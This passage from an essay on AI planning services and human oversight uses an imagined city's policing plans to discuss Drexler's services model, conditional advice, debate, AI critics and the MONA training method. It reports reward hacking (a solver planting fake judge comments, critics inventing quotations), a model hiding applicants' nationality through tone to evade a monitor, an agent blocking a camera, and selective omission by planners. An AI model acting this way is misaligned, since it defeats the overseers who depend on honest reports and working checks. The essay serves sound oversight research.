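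*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Teams answering questions with AI help gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of the chances for the AI to correct them. Having their own initial answer before taking the AI's advice may have protected them. But when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time. In the city, services trained to lower the same crime count might often agree, and the mayor could easily mistake this for independent confirmation.

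Like the experiments on selection, these experiments use quick questions with an answer key. The mayor's office has more time and a staff, but it doesn't have an answer key.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a team led by researchers at Anthropic (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which someone handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% about society and culture, and under 1% about software.

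Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as disempowerment if the person's beliefs stay accurate and their actions still fit their values. They found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations. People appeared to adopt false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they did something they seemed to regret, such as sending a message the AI had written and later saying "it wasn't me".

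They found no confirmed case in which someone's value judgments had changed for the worse. But they could detect such a change only if the person noticed it and said so in the same conversation, and people whose values have changed may not regret it.

Users similarly overlooked some harms when they rated conversations. They gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they had adopted false beliefs. They gave one less often than usual to conversations that had led them to do things they regretted. Developers who selected models by these ratings would tend to remove the harms that users notice and keep the others. In a separate test, a standard reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers, so actual training may be less biased than the raw ratings.

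Moderate and severe risks also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, because the people giving ratings may have changed as well as the models.

### Testing whether a choice is still human

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often principals overrule their agents, but they warn that agents may hold back proposals they expect the principal to reject. The mayor might never overrule a service that has learned what the mayor will sign, whether or not its plans serve the city well.

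The city could learn more by mixing a few deliberately flawed plans in with the real ones and comparing how often the mayor's office rejects flawed plans with how often it rejects sound ones. The gap between the two rates would be zero for an office that approves everything and 100 percentage points for one that makes no mistakes. In the experiment with the four interfaces, the gap was about 11 points.

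A more direct test is to change the goals and see whether the plan changes. The city could tell the services that victims' trust matters more than anything else, then compare the new plans with the old ones. If the plans stay much the same whatever goals the city sets, then people's goals have little influence on them, however carefully the mayor reads each plan before signing.

This test also separates harmless delegation from a loss of control. A patient may accept everything a good doctor recommends, in which case the doctor has real authority by Aghion and Tirole's definition. But the patient's goals still shape the treatment, because the doctor would have prescribed something else if the patient had cared more about staying alert than about avoiding pain.

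The city would have to choose the alternative goals carefully. Better street lighting might be the best plan whether a city is worried about robbery or about fear, so an unchanged plan doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. A service could also rewrite the plan's introduction and leave the patrols as they were, so the city should compare budgets and staffing instead of stated aims.

Changing the goals in the instructions won't reveal whether the mayor's own goals have already shifted. To find that out, the city needs a comparison with people the services haven't influenced. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for single decisions by comparing people who received AI advice with a control group who decided alone. A city could ask residents what they want from the police before it hires any AI services, ask again five years later, and ask the same questions in a similar city without the services.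 A difference would suggest that the services had influenced residents, but wouldn't show whether the influence was for the worse. The city could then show residents their old and new answers, explain what happened in between, and ask which answers they stand by.

The mayor's office should also know what would happen if it refused every plan this spring. If the police could no longer organize patrols by themselves, the mayor would have to approve one of the plans, however bad they all were. The city could test whether the police still can by running one district for a month on a plan written by its own officers.

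## Does advice that is not designed to be accepted avoid the problem?

The planning services in the imagined city compete for the mayor's signature, so a service can gain as much by making a plan easy to sign as by making it good. Drexler suggested in his 2019 report that developers could optimize an adviser for how well its advice would work if people followed it, and give it no credit for getting them to follow it. This *conditional advice* would leave the adviser with no reason to flatter the mayor or play down a plan's risks. But it applies to the last stage of the process, after AI systems have already written, scored and discarded most of the plans.

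### From a request to a short menu

Drexler's most detailed example of planning is engineering design. A client tells a conversational system what they want, using words, sketches and references to earlier designs. A second system turns this into technical specifications and helps the client refine the goals and constraints. The core of the process then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. The scoring covers the client's stated goals, as well as constraints too general or obvious to mention. Designs that pass are screened and compared again before anyone builds them, and experience with the finished product informs later designs.

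For bigger decisions, Drexler wants services to offer a menu of options because people's preferences may not reduce to a single consistent formula. He thinks a decision maker in a hurry could scan the "presumably excellent options" and choose by gut feeling. That is reasonable if the options really are excellent, but gut feeling can't do much to make up for bad options.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapts the process to language models. People give their goals as prompts to several models, which write a variety of plans. Other models criticize and compare the plans to help with the selection. Separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, and independent monitoring guides revisions. One very capable model could play all of these roles, because Drexler divides the work without limiting how intelligent each part can be. He also writes that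 "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection", which would introduce some judging by foresight. In *Role Architectures*, published the same spring, he adds that humans should do the choosing and that no single proposal or action should carry very high stakes.

Drexler has kept this structure in his essay series, *AI Prospects*. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, puts more emphasis on rivalry, with planners competing to write the best proposals and advisers competing to find problems in them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back on two years of essays, describes much the same cycle of proposing, choosing, acting and revising.

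People can do less of the choosing in this process than they seem to. Suppose a service drafts 1,000 policing plans, scores them all and shows the mayor the best three. Cutting 1,000 plans to three takes about 8.4 halvings of the list, and cutting three to one takes 1.6. By this count, scoring accounts for 84% of the selection, all before the mayor sees any plans. If the service drafts a million plans, the figure is 92%. Even if the mayor reads all three finalists closely and judges them by foresight, the service has already chosen them based on their forecast results.

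### Scoring advice as if people had followed it

Suppose a service can recommend one of two changes to the police. It could merge two units that do overlapping work, which would be worth 10 to the city but would annoy both commanders, so the mayor has only a 30% chance of approving it. Or it could add patrols on shopping streets, which would be worth 6 and has a 90% chance of approval. If the mayor says no, the city gains 0.

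| Recommendation | Worth if followed | Chance of approval | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the units | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Add patrols | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

A service rewarded for results will recommend the patrols. It can also raise its reward by persuading the mayor, because every ten percentage points of approval adds 0.6 for the patrols or 1.0 for the merger. If it could raise the mayor's chance of approving the merger above 54%, it would recommend the merger instead. Persuasion might lead to the better plan, but the service would gain just as much by concealing the merger's drawbacks as by explaining its benefits. Drexler expects that a system optimized for results would, at a minimum, distort its assessments of costs, benefits and risks to get fallible clients to agree.

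A service that gives conditional advice scores 10 for the merger and 6 for the patrols, whatever the mayor decides, so it recommends the merger. If v is a plan's worth when followed and p is the chance that the client follows it, the reward for results is p × v and the conditional reward is v. The service therefore can't increase its conditional reward by pushing the client to accept the plan. Drexler doesn't claim that the idea is new.

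On its own, a conditional recommendation can leave the city worse off. If the mayor hears only about the merger, the city gains 3.0 on average, whereas a service that allowed for the mayor's reluctance would have proposed the patrols, for an average gain of 5.4. Human aides often make such allowances, and doing so isn't always manipulation. Offering a menu of plans solves most of this problem. If the service presents both plans, and a mayor who rejects the merger still approves the patrols 90% of the time, the average gain is 3.0 + 0.7 × 5.4 = 6.78. So it makes sense to combine conditional scoring with a menu, as Drexler does.

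Averaging results only over the clients that approved a plan would also reward persuasion, because a service could raise its average by discouraging clients who would benefit less. Suppose the merger is worth 16 in cities where the two units get along and 4 in cities where they feud, with equal numbers of each. The true average is 10. A service that words its proposal to put off the feuding cities will show an average of 16, even though each of those cities misses a benefit worth 4. To avoid this, developers would have to estimate what the plan would do in every city that might use it, including those that rejected it. They could also ask some cities to choose by lottery between plans they find acceptable, and compare the results.

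A plan's success can also depend on how people feel about it. Officers who believe in the merger will probably work harder to make it succeed. A service could therefore oversell the merger to raise its value *if followed*, even though the service earns nothing for approval itself. Drexler's argument addresses the client's decision to accept the advice, not this incentive. The city could have one service write the plan and another explain it, and give the second no credit for how the plan turns out.

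### The adviser still needs a forecast

In the example, someone already knew that the merger was worth 10. In practice, nobody observes the results of rejected plans, and the results of accepted plans arrive late, so the score has to be largely a forecast. The optimizer's curse therefore still inflates the winning forecast, even if the service isn't designed to influence the mayor's decision.

A forecast can also be accurate but leave out something people care about. If the city asks for the fewest reported crimes, a service giving conditional advice will still recommend plan B, with its closed front desks and long online form, even though the service is not designed to get the mayor to sign.

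Drexler acknowledges that avoiding manipulation doesn't help rule out options that satisfy a goal in some perverse way, which depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. Conditional advice can stop a service from manipulating the mayor, but its plan can still score well on the measure without achieving what the measure was meant to track. Both problems occur in the gradual-failure scenario.

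To improve the assessment, Drexler suggests AI models that predict what people would approve or disapprove of. These could help ensure that a plan doesn't overlook important concerns, and could drop options with foreseeable and very bad side effects. He also wants AI systems to question clients about what they want, report possible failures to users and regulators, and keep monitoring a design once it is in use. A predictive model might well catch the closed front desks, since residents' dislike of them is easy to predict. It would probably do worse with harms that people have never encountered and have no opinion about.

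He also proposes judging options by Pareto-optimality. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This lets a service build a menu without deciding how much one benefit is worth in terms of another. But the menu still depends on which respects the service considers. The three policing plans show how much:

| What the service compares | Plans left on the menu |
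|---|---|
| Reported crimes only | B |
| Reported crimes and actual violent crimes | A, B and C |
| Actual violent crimes and victims' willingness to report | C |

If a service leaves something important out of its comparison, it can discard a good plan before anyone sees it. For example, a mayor whose service doesn't consider privacy would never see a plan that is much better for residents' privacy but slightly worse than its rivals on everything the service compares.

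A longer list of concerns creates a different difficulty. If a service compares 1,000 plans in two respects, and the scores are unrelated, about 7 plans will be Pareto-optimal on average. With three respects there will be about 29, and with five about 157. No mayor will read 157 plans, so someone has to cut them down to a handful. Whoever does that decides which plans the mayor sees, a power that conditional scoring was never meant to limit.

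### Clients also choose their advisers

Even if developers solve all of these problems and build an excellent conditional adviser, it still has to find customers. Suppose two services start with equal market shares, and one always recommends the merger while the other always recommends the patrols. If each service's business grows in proportion to how often clients accept its advice, the patrol service grows three times as fast. The merger service's share falls from 50% to 25% after one round, then to 10%, and then about 4%.

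The outcome depends heavily on what clients reward:

| How clients reward services | Merger service | Patrol service | Merger service's share after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often clients accept the advice | 30% | 90% | 4% |
| Total results, counting rejected advice as 0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 15% |
| Results per plan followed | 10 | 6 | 82% |

Neither service has lied in this example, and the patrols are a decent plan. Yet the service with the better plan nearly vanishes because cities keep rejecting that plan. It also loses most of the market when clients measure total results with complete accuracy. It wins only if clients track how well each plan worked when followed, which requires patience and good records.

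The example assumes that approval rates stay fixed. If a few cities merge their units and are delighted, others may hear about it, and the merger service would match its competitor's total results once its approval rate reached 54%. This could happen quickly if the benefits showed up within months. If they took ten years, the service might go out of business first, or its developer might start recommending patrols.

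A plan that made the city worse off would spread as fast as a good one if mayors approved it 90% of the time and judged services by how agreeable their advice was. Drexler conceded this point in 2019, writing that if developers succeed according to how much people want their systems' outputs, "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful", much as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He also wrote that effective human oversight isn't enough to avoid enormous problems, because systems that give people what they think they want can still have bad results. He compared this to foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of health.

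Since then this worry has become more prominent in his writing. *Role Architectures* (2023) describes selection for appealing results as an irreducible incentive for AI systems to affect the world "even without intent or planning". In it he compares AI systems to domesticated species, and notes that these include tobacco as well as corn. In *The Resource Frame*, which he substantially revised in January 2026, his primary concern is that AI systems will evolve towards pleasing people, with catastrophic consequences for human agency, judgment and values. He gives social media algorithms as an example of systems that cause harm while doing just what people selected them to do, and cites *What failure looks like*.

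Drexler and Christiano no longer disagree much on this point. Drexler still thinks that dividing up the work makes powerful AI far easier to control, but he says his structure addresses some ways of failing, mitigates others and leaves some unaddressed. It seems at best to mitigate the selection of appealing advisers, because that selection happens between services, while the structure mostly governs what happens inside a project. In 2019 he expected that countering AI-enabled deception would probably require AI-enabled communication that influences large audiences. That remedy is uncomfortable because the public would have to distinguish one persuasive AI campaign from another.

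More simply, a large buyer, such as a national government buying planning services for all its cities, could pay developers by results per plan followed, regardless of how popular their advice was. That would protect the merger service within one country, but it would not fix the forecasts. It would also work only while the government was under no pressure to switch to whichever services grew fastest elsewhere.

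### When the plan itself is dangerous

The problems described so far come from ordinary plans that leave something out. Some AI safety researchers have a more basic objection to relying on AI advice. They argue that a powerful enough plan can be dangerous no matter who chooses it or carries it out. The objection came up in a 2021 online discussion, when Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested that AI systems that solve intellectual problems might be safer than systems that pursue outcomes in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world."

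Yudkowsky also described the kind of problem-solving he had in mind as a search for something whose predicted results get a high score from a scoring function. He would be very surprised if the problems he cared about did not have this form. The generate-and-test core of Drexler's design process clearly has it. Scoring advice conditionally changes only what the score counts, and the system still searches for the plan whose consequences would score highest if someone carried it out.

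*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that don't kill everyone. The difficulty is in the search rather than in the AI system that makes decisions and acts, so it also affects an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. On this view, putting a human between the oracle and the world doesn't remove the danger if the human can't tell which of the oracle's plans are safe.

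Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied a similar argument to Drexler's services model in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects that splitting AI into separate services will go wrong in one of two ways. Either the services will lack the heart of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain so much general intelligence that developers face the whole alignment problem inside it. He wrote this as a reply to an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real people whose plans he discussed.

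Ngo argued to Yudkowsky that an AI system could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was plausible for formal proofs, which a machine can check, but said that science is different. It requires hypotheses about the real world and often experiments, and designing an experiment already means planning to bring about particular effects. Ngo thought a system could have a little of that ability without having a lot, for instance if it had trained only on tasks lasting hours or days and lost track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky asked what anyone would do with a system weakened in this way, since something can be very safe and still have few uses.

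The standard he had in mind was an AI system able to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. A policing plan needs far less power, and a service that searches through a thousand ways to arrange patrols is unlikely to find anything lethal. The objection applies much more strongly to services that redesign whole industries or military forces, as they do in Christiano's 2021 story.

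### Hidden hazards and plans that work as scored

A plan can be bad because of a hidden hazard or because of effects it describes openly. Suppose a service proposes to cut burglaries by having residents tell the police when they will be on holiday, so that patrols can watch the empty houses. The plan scores well, but it also creates a list of every empty house in the city, which burglars would pay for. This hazard is hidden because nobody scoring the plan thought of it. Plan B has no hidden hazard. Anyone who reads it can see that the front desks will close and that fewer people will report crimes, and that is what happens.

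Drexler would reject the first half of Soares's dilemma, because in *The Open Agency Model* a model of any ability can fill any of the roles. His reply to the second half doesn't depend on trusting each service. The service that writes a plan doesn't carry it out, people can discard the plan, and the systems that do carry it out have limited tasks, budgets and schedules. His 2019 report adds that developers select components for doing their task efficiently, so doing anything else makes a component less likely to be selected. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that it would be hard for services to collude in hiding a danger if there were many of them, with different training, opposing jobs and few ways to communicate, since any one of them could expose the others.

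These safeguards would give the city a fair chance of catching the problem with the holiday list. A rival service looking for flaws would probably think of burglars, and a trial in one district might reveal the leak while the list was still short. The safeguards would help less if a danger appeared only after every district had adopted the plan, or if the plan was too complicated for anyone to explain. Drexler's advice to reject poorly explained plans is sensible here, but it means giving up some of the highest-scoring ones, and a city might be reluctant to do that while its neighbours were adopting them.

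In *Role Architectures*, Drexler said that language models trained only to predict text had falsified the claim that intelligence entails goals. But he also noted that further training on human ratings could give models strong and possibly perverse preferences. Developers now train their models heavily on many kinds of scores, and some models have learned to cheat to raise their scores. Drexler's safeguards therefore have to work with planners that may be trying to get a plan past the checks.

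Plan B gets through the same safeguards easily. The service can explain it clearly. Rival services have little reason to object, because the city scores them by reported crime too. A critic who checks the forecast will find it correct. If the city tries the plan in one district, reported crime there will fall by 20%, as promised, and the monitoring system will show that the project is on budget and on target. The sensible revision will then be to extend the plan to every district. Each small step makes the city more confident in the plan.

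Commenters on *The Open Agency Model* debated a similar problem. One objected that even if each AI system were mostly aligned, the whole arrangement would still be under strong pressure, for example to obtain a larger budget. Another replied that there was also enormous pressure in favour of alignment, because a system that lied would leave a record, and people would stop using it once they found out. That may well discourage lying, but it does nothing about plan B, which contains no lies to find.

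The two kinds of bad plan become harder to tell apart as the search gets more powerful. A hazard is often hidden only because nobody included it in the score, and a stronger search will find more plans that score well by sacrificing whatever was left out. Yudkowsky's worry and the closed front desks both involve this kind of sacrifice, though one ends in catastrophe and the other in a badly policed city. The mayor could see what is wrong with plan B by reading it attentively, but reading might reveal nothing about a plan far beyond human understanding.

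For plans that people can still understand, Drexler's process gives them two chances to raise a missing goal: the conversation about goals at the beginning and the choice at the end. The city could add a third during the trial by asking someone outside the mayor's office to decide what else to check in the trial district, without telling the services in advance. If that person happened to ask recent victims how they had got on with the online form, the city would learn what was wrong with plan B before any other district adopted it. The services couldn't have prepared for an unannounced question, although they could prepare for it the following spring if the city asked it again.

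## Can AI critics help people judge plans before the results are in?

A plan that reorganizes the police, the courts and public housing might run to thousands of pages, and the mayor's office would need help to judge it before seeing results. Some of that help could come from a *critic*, an AI system that looks for faults in another system's plan and reports them to the people choosing. In Christiano's 2021 story, AI watchdogs do this job well at first, but eventually nobody can tell their real warnings from invented ones. How long critics stay useful depends on whether they improve as fast as the AI systems that write the plans, and on whether people can use what they report.

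### What Drexler proposed

In his 2019 report, Drexler suggests several aids to human judgment, including many rival critics, any of which could expose a flaw that the others tried to hide. He adds that the critics could be fixed copies with no memory of earlier cases, which would make it hard for them to build up cooperation. He concludes that adding systems can make the whole arrangement safer even if nobody trusts any one of them.

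Another is the model of human approval, which developers could train on news, history, fiction, court records and moral philosophy, all full of people reacting to what others do. They could also invite the public to fool the model with difficult cases, then train it on those. Drexler points out that such a model predicts how people would react to an event, not the event itself. It can catch a perverse plan whose consequences someone has foreseen, but may miss consequences that nobody foresaw. The model would probably predict anger if the city described plan B as closing the front desks and discouraging victims, but might predict approval if the city described it as moving complaints online.

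Drexler also expects approval criteria to be fairly simple for self-driving cars but perhaps intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Such effects are common among the plans a government would most want help with.

He also suggests that AI systems should ask people for advice when they expect people to care about something but are unsure whether they would approve. He thinks AI systems will predict what people care about more reliably than what they will approve of. The mayor could also ask the service to explain any step. But a service that is trying to get its plan accepted has a reason to give a persuasive explanation, so the mayor would need a critic for the explanation too.

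### Is judging a plan easier than proposing one?

In December 2022, Christiano discussed this with a more pessimistic researcher, who imagined an AI planner and an AI supervisor that helps people evaluate the planner's proposals. The arrangement works for plans that cover a day. Then the planner learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, and people approve it because the supervisor cannot evaluate plans that long. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan that far ahead, and why the supervisor hadn't learned to evaluate such plans in the same way.

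In Christiano's simplest version, a single neural network is both planner and supervisor. It learns from the same data in both roles, including the results of any experiments the planner runs, so anything it learns about the world is available for both. As planner, it earns reward when people, with the supervisor's help, judge that a plan's consequences would be good. As supervisor, it earns reward when people judge its answers to be accurate. Christiano worried that the network might use some knowledge in planning but leave it out of its answers. For example, it might choose plan B because victims will give up on the online form, but when the mayor asks why reported crime will fall, it might mention only the modern software.

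The researcher then argued that a planner would come to rely on tools and other AI systems until much of the planning happened outside the network. Christiano replied that this only moves the problem to the next system, because someone still has to explain why that system would be so hard to supervise. But he accepted that evaluations might not be good enough, even with AI help.

A supervisor that knows as much as the planner might still fail, because it has to make people understand every serious flaw, while the planner only has to find one that they miss. People also score the supervisor's answers, so it too can learn to say what they find convincing. Any grader's job gets harder once proposals are optimized to pass its checks.

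In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describe how this could happen without any AI system trying to deceive people. They discuss AI agents that do safety research and help estimate whether the next AI system is safe. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

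Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of a service's plans are flawed, 80 obviously and 20 subtly. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws but only 10% of the subtle ones, and each round of training eliminates the flaws they caught in the previous round.

| Rounds of training | Flawed plans | Share caught by reviewers | Flawed plans that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 74% | 26 |
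| 1 | 26 | 35% | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14% | 15 |

Training helps here, since fewer flawed plans get through each time. But a city that tested its reviewers before the training would think they still catch three quarters of flaws, when they now catch one in seven. The outcome is worse if a subtle flaw also raises a plan's score, as in plan B, because training then produces more plans with that flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why AI mistakes may be hard to find. Some will not resemble human mistakes. For instance, an AI agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Other mistakes may occur in arguments that no human can follow.

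They also note that most fields recover from undetected errors because later experiments expose them. Safety researchers can't rely on this if a single mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system. The imagined city can usually detect a bad policing plan after a year or two by surveying victims. The argument is therefore strongest for plans whose failures would stay hidden or be irreversible.

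### Debates in front of a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to help the judge. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides who is right. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

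The early results were mixed. In 2022, short debates about a story did not help judges answer questions about it. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another 2024 experiment, in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. A mayor who listens to one very capable planning service is in a similar position.

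Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test on people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about obscure developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

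Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but with only about a hundred people in each condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Debate seems mainly to have undone false beliefs.

Combining people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped them and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing. Judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. A city could use this by asking several people to judge a plan separately and delaying the decision if few of them are confident.

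People also became more accurate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested them on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, versus 70.1% for the human judges.

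AI judges did less well in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. The mayor's office could not assume that a debate would help if it handed the judging to another AI system.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether an AI critic helps a weaker model judge if a stronger model's solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles are correct. The critic was a second copy of the stronger model and could agree or disagree with the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

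The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without checking who was right. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the first critique had no measurable effect. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can't establish a general rule, but people can easily test for both conditions before they rely on a critic.

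A critic might write that plan B's online form will put victims off. The mayor's office would learn something it can use by asking twenty recent victims to try the form, but not by noting that the critic disagrees with the planner and moving on.

### When the planner trains against the judge

In these experiments, the judges faced arguments from models that had not been trained on their verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the harder case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using only a weaker AI judge's verdicts as its reward. They knew the right answers but used them only for evaluation.

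Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. It inserted comments made to look like the judge's, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the other version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. If the judge sided with the solver in six of eight votes, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

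With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic made little difference to peak accuracy, but stability matters more in practice, because without the correct answers, nobody would know when to stop training.

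The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge favored. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, though a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made unsupported claims and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the weak judge more reliable, even though the replies often contained many accusations and capital letters.

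Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions but learned to find fault anyway, because they got more reward whenever the solver lost. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, but the critic learned this only slowly. Ordinary incentives can thus produce the kind of auditor that always reports a problem, as in Christiano's 2021 story. A city that rewarded AI critics whenever it rejected a plan would probably get objections to every plan.

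All of this happened in mathematics, where a judge can check an argument line by line. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to spot when the question has no verifiable answer. Whether residents will trust the police in five years is such a question.

Judging plans gets harder as the gap in ability between planner and judge widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. In debates on the paper's main set of questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. That is good news for cities that can improve their judges. But the paper also modelled a chain of AI systems, each checking a stronger one, and estimated that debate would succeed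 only 51.7% of the time across a total gap of 400 points, and less often for stronger systems.

### Critics with the same blind spots

Drexler's argument for many rival critics addresses collusion. But critics can also miss the same flaw because they learned from similar data, and then there is no collusion for a rival to expose.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three AI models from different companies on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

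This greatly reduces the value of a second opinion. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three AI models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred are worth only 1.3. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 4.8. The city would gain more from a few critics that make different mistakes than from a hundred similar ones.

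Buying critics from several developers makes them somewhat less likely to share the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Errors were also more alike among accurate models, so a city that bought the best critic from each company might still get critics that make similar mistakes.

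In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend after correcting for chance agreement. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

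Using different models can help when AI critics discuss a plan. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of copies of one model. In those panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

The evidence behind a plan can have the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that support the same conclusion and depend on the same unproven assumption. Someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Many proposals for AI oversight divide a large question into smaller ones, but this doesn't solve the problem, because people still have to combine the answers and know which of them could be wrong for the same reason. Ten critics might each approve one part of a policing plan while all assuming that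 residents will keep reporting crimes as before.

### Approving steps before the results arrive

AI critics are meant to help people judge plans better. Another approach changes what the planner is rewarded for, so that it has no incentive to learn plans that people can't judge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed one such method at Google DeepMind, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

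In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward over time. If closing the front desks this year leads to a lower crime count next year, it gets credit for the closure. Under MONA, the reward for an action is

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment, before the results are in, of how useful the action will be. Next year's count adds nothing. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

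Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had never seen. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs were better.

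In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but ordinary training taught the model to convey it through tone. The model described a Welsh applicant's expenses, which nearly equalled income, as a low ratio of debt to income, but warned that the same expenses left an English applicant with identical finances very little to spare. When trained with MONA, the model was about as accurate as it could be without using nationality.

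The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole while monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole for extra reward. MONA prevented this too, because obstructing the camera earned no immediate reward.

The overseer didn't have to detect the trick in any of these settings, which is MONA's main attraction. But the approval must not depend on the outcome. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval of each rewritten application on how well a fixed copy of the model then decided the loan. The model went back to conveying nationality through tone, because that helped the copy.

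Asking a forecaster to predict the outcome can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who relies on a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it. Likewise, if the mayor's office approves steps based on predictions of next year's crime count, it will approve plan B, so it has to ask instead whether each step would be good for residents.

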